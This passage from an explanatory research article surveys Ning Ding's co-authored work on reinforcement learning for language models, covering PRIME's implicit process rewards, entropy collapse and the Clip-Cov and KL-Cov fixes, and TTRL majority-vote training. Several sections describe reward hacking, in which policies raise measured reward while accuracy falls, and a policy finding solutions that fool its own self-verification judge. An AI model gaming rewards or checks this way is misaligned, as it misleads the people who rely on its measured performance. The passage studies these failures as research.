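With RLOO, outcome rewards raised the average by 8.1 points and implicit rewards added 4.1 more, about a third of the total gain. The gains with REINFORCE and GRPO were under two points, and one of the seven tests has only 30 problems, so both are weak evidence. The advantage over plain RLOO persisted in longer training, at 3.7 points after 800 steps, and was 4.4 points when the policy generated 16 answers per prompt.

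PRIME also learned faster than RLOO, reaching the same training reward in 40% as many steps. Each PRIME step took longer, 680 seconds to RLOO's 531 by the team's timings, but training was still about twice as fast overall.

### Does updating the reward model prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. It is more likely with a fixed reward model, because as the policy changes, it writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Training then reinforces whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly. PRIME retrains the reward model on the policy's latest answers, as marked by the checking program, so that these errors don't last. Doing the same with step labels would require collecting new ones throughout training.

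Cui's team compared updated and fixed reward models by how often they scored a right answer above a wrong one. The fixed model started out more accurate but got worse as training went on, while the updated ones improved. Updating also led to a better policy. Surprisingly, the plain fine-tuned model was a better starting point for the reward model than one trained on 500,000 extra answers. The team suspects that starting the policy and its reward model from the same model helps.

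These results show that a fixed reward model becomes less accurate during training and that updating it helps. They are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that PRIME is "fundamentally mitigating reward hacking". The accuracy test compares whole answers, so a reward model could score well while giving credit to the wrong steps. The advantage also includes the outcome reward throughout training, which limits what a policy can gain from bad step rewards. Updating the reward model does not fix faults in the checking program.

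The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that adding up imperfect step rewards compounds their errors, so a model can gain from steps scored higher than they deserve. It also describes PURE, an alternative method that scores an answer by its worst step.

### Simple recipes and outside comparisons

In December 2025, He, Qu and colleagues argued for simpler training in *JustRL*, with Ding and Liu as corresponding authors and Cui as a co-author. They trained two small models with GRPO, using only right-or-wrong rewards. Other teams working on models of this size had added training stages, settings that changed during training, and penalties for long answers. He's team used one stage and the same settings throughout.

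The first model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, improved its score from 37.7% to 54.9% on nine math tests. ProRL-V2, a nine-stage method applied to the same model, reached 53.1% with about twice the computation. The second model improved from 56.7% to 64.3% with the same settings as the first. Two plausible improvements lowered scores on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The plain recipe reached about 55%, but the score levelled off at 50% with a penalty for overlong answers, and at 45% with both the penalty and a more lenient answer checker.

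JustRL shows that a model can improve greatly without process rewards, but it did not test whether adding them would have helped. PRIME's team had run their own method on the same DeepSeek model, so the two can be roughly compared. PRIME raised the AIME score from 28.8% to 32.1% in 447 GPU-hours. JustRL raised it from 29.9% to 52.6%, but used about 11,500 GPU-hours (32 GPUs for about 15 days), around 26 times as many. Nobody in the group has published a comparison of the two using equal compute. The JustRL team cautions that its results cover only math and small models, and that it can't say which part of the recipe matters most.

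Outcome rewards may do better than the pen example suggests. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that GRPO already gives credit to individual steps when sampled answers begin the same way. Suppose two answers both start with "twelve pens make four packs" and only one reaches $7. The reward for that first step in one answer cancels the penalty for it in the other, so training acts on the steps where the answers differ.

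Outside researchers who tested PRIME have had mixed results. In *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found it more accurate than outcome-only GRPO. But judging from their figures, PRIME took nearly twice as many GPU-hours as GRPO to reach the same performance, whereas Cui's team had measured it as faster than RLOO. Wu, Liang and colleagues blame PRIME's extra reward model, which takes up memory and needs constant updating. They were promoting a competing method that derives step rewards from the policy itself, so they had an interest in finding PRIME inefficient.

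Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that training determines only the sum of an answer's token rewards and leaves its division among the tokens "weakly identified". In the pen example the rewards were 0.035, 0 and −0.069. Rewards of −0.035, 0 and 0 would give almost the same sum, and so almost the same training loss, but would penalize the first step for the third step's mistake.

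Their experiments suggest that the problem occurs in practice. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the faulty step in a solution, a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model trained by Yuan's method had an F1 of 25.4. Gao's team kept the log ratio but trained the model to predict the final outcome from every partial answer, which raised F1 to 39.1. The gap was much smaller for choosing among whole answers, with 26.3% for Yuan's method and 28.1% for Gao's. So a reward model can do fairly well on the kind of test Yuan's team ran on MATH and still be poor at locating errors. Gao's comparison uses a very small model, and larger ones may divide the credit better.

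Two studies of other process rewards also suggest that rewarding every step isn't better simply because it provides more rewards. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used process rewards only on prompts where every sampled answer had failed. Plain GRPO averaged 63.0% on six math tests, and adding one of two existing process reward models gave 62.9% or 63.3%, depending on the model. Only the paper's own reward model brought a substantial gain. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried a wide range of process rewards on logic and linear algebra, with three sizes of model, and reports that none worked. Neither study tested PRIME. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME applies only to tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome.

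### Token-level scores from a teacher

Ding returned to dense rewards as one of three corresponding authors on *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, April 2026). In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. The score is the log ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to the student's. This is the formula for implicit process rewards, with the teacher as the reward model and the student as the reference. The paper investigated when such scores help.

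Li and colleagues taught the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with two teachers in turn. With JustRL's version of the same model as its teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, slightly better at math than the JustRL teacher, produced no improvement. When the JustRL model was itself the student, learning from the larger model erased its gains from reinforcement learning. They conclude that a teacher must reason in a similar way to its student and have learned something the student hasn't.

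On average, the failed teacher rated right answers above wrong ones about as reliably as the successful teacher did. The team suspects it failed because its token scores pulled the student in conflicting directions and largely cancelled out, but they haven't tested this directly.

The teacher's guidance also weakened as answers grew longer. When the teacher took over after the student's first 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. Training worked best with answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or more, it became unstable, and the instability began at the ends of the answers. Token-level scores were thus least reliable in these experiments for long reasoning, where a single reward at the end also gives the least guidance.

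## How far does he think reinforcement learning can take language models?

In Ding's joint papers, how far reinforcement learning can take a language model depends on whether the model keeps trying new approaches and whether something outside it checks its answers. Three studies develop this view. Ding is the last author and a corresponding author of two, one on policy entropy (2025) and one on training without answer keys (2026). He is the second-to-last author of the third, TTRL (2025), before Bowen Zhou.

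### Policy entropy and a predictable ceiling

Policy entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token choices are. If *p* is the probability of each possible token, the entropy at that point in an answer is

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

If a policy gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06 and the policy will hardly ever sample the second. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy samples, so a policy with very low entropy has little left to learn from.

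Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models on math and programming problems without doing anything to keep entropy up. The models came from four families and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Entropy fell towards zero every time, and test scores rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates brought 76% of the improvement and used up 73% of the entropy. The scores followed a simple curve:

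*R* = −*a* e^*H* + *b*

Here *R* is test accuracy, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and its training data. When *H* reaches 0, e^*H* is 1, so accuracy can't rise above *b* − *a*. If *a* were 15 and *b* were 60, for example, the model would score 33% at an entropy of 0.6 and 43% at 0.1. Further training could then add only two points, because accuracy would be 45% at zero entropy.

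A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted scores over the next 200 to within about one percentage point. Three training algorithms, including PRIME, gave the same curve, so the ceiling seems to depend on the model and the data. The curve's constants also changed smoothly with model size, so a team could estimate a large model's final score from runs on small ones.

A good fit doesn't show that falling entropy causes the plateau. Both quantities change fast at first and slowly later, and a model that had learned all it could from its problems would also become more certain. Cui and colleagues doubt that the law is universal, because other teams saw different patterns with other models or with training answers that didn't come from the policy.

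### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

The explanation for the fall in entropy is on firmer ground. For one update with learning rate η,

change in *H* ≈ −η Cov(log π, π · *A*)

where π is a token's probability and *A* is its advantage, as in PRIME. The covariance is positive when the tokens that the policy already favours also tend to have the higher advantages.

In the pen problem, the policy chooses between a minus and a plus sign for the voucher. If minus has a probability of 0.9 and a reward raises it to 0.95, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If minus starts at 0.1 and rises to 0.2, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.50. A competent model's most probable choices are usually right, so the first case is more common. In a run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the covariance stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely matched the fall in entropy.

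A few tokens account for much of the effect. In the first step of training, the average covariance was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. A log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall far below it, so these extreme values probably come mostly from unlikely tokens in wrong answers, which training makes even less likely.

Cui and colleagues first tried the standard remedies. A bonus for entropy had little effect when it was small and made entropy explode when it was large, and the one setting that kept entropy stable didn't improve accuracy. A penalty for moving away from the reference model also kept entropy stable, but accuracy got worse. They then designed two methods that act only on the tokens with high covariance:

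- **Clip-Cov** takes a random sample of these tokens, 0.02% of all tokens in the batch, and leaves them out of the update.
- **KL-Cov** keeps them in the update but penalises any change in their probabilities since the policy wrote the answer. It covers the top 0.2% of tokens for the 7B model and the top 0.02% for the 32B model.

The scores, in percent, compare both with plain GRPO:

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reported average of 7 tests |
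|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 78.8 | 38.6 |
| 7B, Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 80.4 | 40.4 |
| 7B, KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 80.8 | 40.6 |
| 32B, GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 | 45.8 |
| 32B, Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| 32B, KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 | 52.2 |

The gains are modest for the 7B model and substantial for the 32B one. The reported averages don't quite match the individual scores, and a plain mean puts Clip-Cov slightly ahead on the 7B model. Once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. The ceiling therefore applies to one way of training and can be raised. But Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the level of entropy they maintained and the model's accuracy, so more entropy isn't better in itself.

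The training library veRL documents both methods in *Recipe* (2025), and other researchers have since refined or tested them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive an exact threshold, e^(−*H*), for a small change to a single token. Rewarding the token lowers entropy if its probability is above the threshold and raises entropy if it is below. In the pen example the threshold is 0.72, so rewarding the token with probability 0.9 lowers entropy and rewarding the one with probability 0.1 raises it. Their version for GRPO compares a token with the alternatives at the same point in the answer, while Clip-Cov compares it with the average token in the batch. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that earlier fixes adjust too few tokens and can speed up the collapse.

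The most direct test came in November 2026, when Yu, Li and Wu trained 3B and 7B Qwen models with six methods, including Clip-Cov and KL-Cov (*Not All Entropy Is Equal*). The covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints 95.5% of the time. But entropy was a poor guide to accuracy. One method drove it almost to zero early in training, and the 7B model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500.

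Clip-Cov had the best average of any method on the 3B model, but in its 7B run, accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, and the model's answers ran to the length limit without a final result. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once per method, so the failure may have been bad luck. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Clip-Cov kept entropy between about 0.73 and 0.64 in a run that trained an AI agent, after earlier fixes had failed.

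### TTRL: rewarding agreement with the majority

Cui's experiments all used problems with known answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, asked whether a model could learn without them. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model trains on the questions of the test it is about to take, without seeing the answers. It writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common final result serves as the label. An answer earns a reward of 1 if its result matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. This is a majority-vote reward, although the most common result may have far less than half the votes. The model then trains on 32 of the 64 answers.

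On AIME 2024, TTRL raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. Zuo and colleagues report this gain of 27.3 percentage points as 211%, relative to the low starting score. The same model improved from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Among other model families, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME, while a Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero.

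The trained models also became more accurate than the majority votes they had first learned from. On one set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than that of its initial majority vote. Its votes improved during training, which gave it better labels to learn from. On MATH-500, TTRL did almost as well as training on the test's true answers.

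Zuo and colleagues also suggest that wrong votes do so little damage because many of the rewards are still correct. Suppose ten attempts at the pen problem give $9 three times, the correct $7 twice and five other amounts once each. The vote wrongly picks $9, but the five other amounts still correctly get a reward of zero. On AIME 2024, the vote was right for only 37% of questions at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The 92% makes the method look better than it is. Half of the rewards in the pen example are correct, yet training encourages only the wrong answer of $9 and discourages both correct attempts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and corrects it by checking answers with an outside tool. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in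 Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds safeguards to the voting itself, which raised one model's average on four math tests from 57.6% to 59.7%.

TTRL also helps less when the model has less relevant knowledge. When the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its score rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

### Why training on a model's own votes collapses

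Ding worked on a much less optimistic sequel to TTRL with two of its main authors, Yuxin Zuo and Kaiyan Zhang. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers but no answer key. It distinguishes intrinsic rewards, based on the model's own votes or confidence, from external rewards, based on a source such as a program that runs the model's code. Its main finding is that intrinsic rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences, whether or not these are correct.

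The argument starts from the usual training objective, which balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. If *p* is the probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal update changes *p* to

*p*′ = *p* e^(1/β) / (*p* e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

With β at 1, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.7. An answer that starts at 50% moves to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so the numbers are the same for $7 and for $9. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. Ding and his colleagues prove that the policy ends up giving only its original majority answer if that answer stays in the majority and every update makes it more likely. They extend the analysis to rewards based on confidence.

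The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 math problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked at least as well as rewards based on the true answers. Then the measured reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. The team tried five intrinsic rewards and tuned four settings, including the number of rollouts and the strength of the penalty. Nearly every combination eventually got worse. The most stable one collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

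The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding an answer's total probability produced very short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. With majority voting, performance declined more gradually.

The team also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or the reverse on only three problems, twice for the better and once for the worse. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already had. But training on one problem could also change the answers to others. With each of six problems on which the reward mostly favoured wrong solutions, the model learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. This may be how TTRL's votes improved during training, which the proof rules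 out by assuming a fixed majority.

Over 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. The policy did move about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32, though that is a fairly small difference to explain a total collapse. Training on the 40 questions of one competition was also stable, which supports using TTRL on small test sets.

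In the oddest experiment, the model trained on 32 problems where nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and its scores on two other math tests still went up. These gains can't have come from learning correct answers. They may have come partly from formatting, since He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the early improvement to models learning how to present a final answer.

They also used the collapse to test which base models are worth training. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority-vote rewards gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. They say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that the true answers would give, and measuring that requires the answers.

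The main runs use a small model, and the comparisons between models go up to only about 8 billion parameters, which is a narrow basis for calling collapse inevitable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout the run. By the paper's reasoning, models whose confidence is a better guide to correctness should last longer, and the largest models may be among them. The formula still gives no reason to expect voting to correct an answer that such a model confidently gets wrong.

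### Checking answers instead of counting them

He and his colleagues expect external rewards to scale further. They tested one such reward, self-verification, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. A solution takes some search to find but only one line of arithmetic to check. The model wrote a solution and was then prompted separately to judge whether it was correct, and this judgement was used as the reward.

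Two base models trained this way on 4,000 puzzles became more accurate than they did with an entropy reward. The judgements became less reliable around step 200, when the policy found solutions that fooled the judge. They later recovered, while true performance kept rising. A version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The model was its own judge, so the reward was less independent than one from a calculator or a compiler. The base version of the smaller model succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts. Countdown is also unusually easy to check.

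### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions already within its reach, and can even reduce how many problems it solves when it has many attempts at each. Cui and colleagues agree that a ceiling exists if entropy runs out, but they blame the narrow range of answers that a pretrained model gives, not reinforcement learning itself. Their improved scores don't settle the disagreement, because they measure success on a single attempt and Yue's claim is about what the original model could do with many.

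Yu and colleagues came closer to testing it. They sorted correct solutions by strategy and found that every trained model they could assess used a narrower range of strategies than before training. Among the 7B models, the method with the best single-attempt score on MATH-500 (77.2%) solved 92.6% of problems within 64 attempts, while KL-Cov solved 94.0%. These results fit Yue's concern about lost variety and modestly support KL-Cov as a remedy, though the differences are small.

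According to He and colleagues, how far reinforcement learning can take language models depends on where the reward comes from. They conclude that intrinsic rewards can't keep creating new capabilities, because they contain only information already in the model. A compiler or proof checker can reject an answer even when the model assigns it high confidence, and its checks remain equally reliable when the model improves.

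Ding has also written about reinforcement learning in the China Computer Federation's *Computing Magazine*. Ding and Liu's (2025) two-page article on reasoning models, *The Era of Deep Thinking*, appeared in the same issue as Cui and Ding's (2025) longer account of the entropy research.

The 2026 study by He and colleagues, including Ding, looks furthest ahead. They write that on "the path toward superintelligence" human labels will become too expensive, and that reliable ones will be hard to get once models match or surpass experts in a field. They propose replacing them with rewards drawn from ordinary text, for instance by having a model reason about what comes next and comparing its prediction with the actual words. They also propose using tasks where checking is much easier than solving, such as code that a computer can run or proofs in the formal language Lean. They list extending such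 checks to new scientific fields as an open problem.
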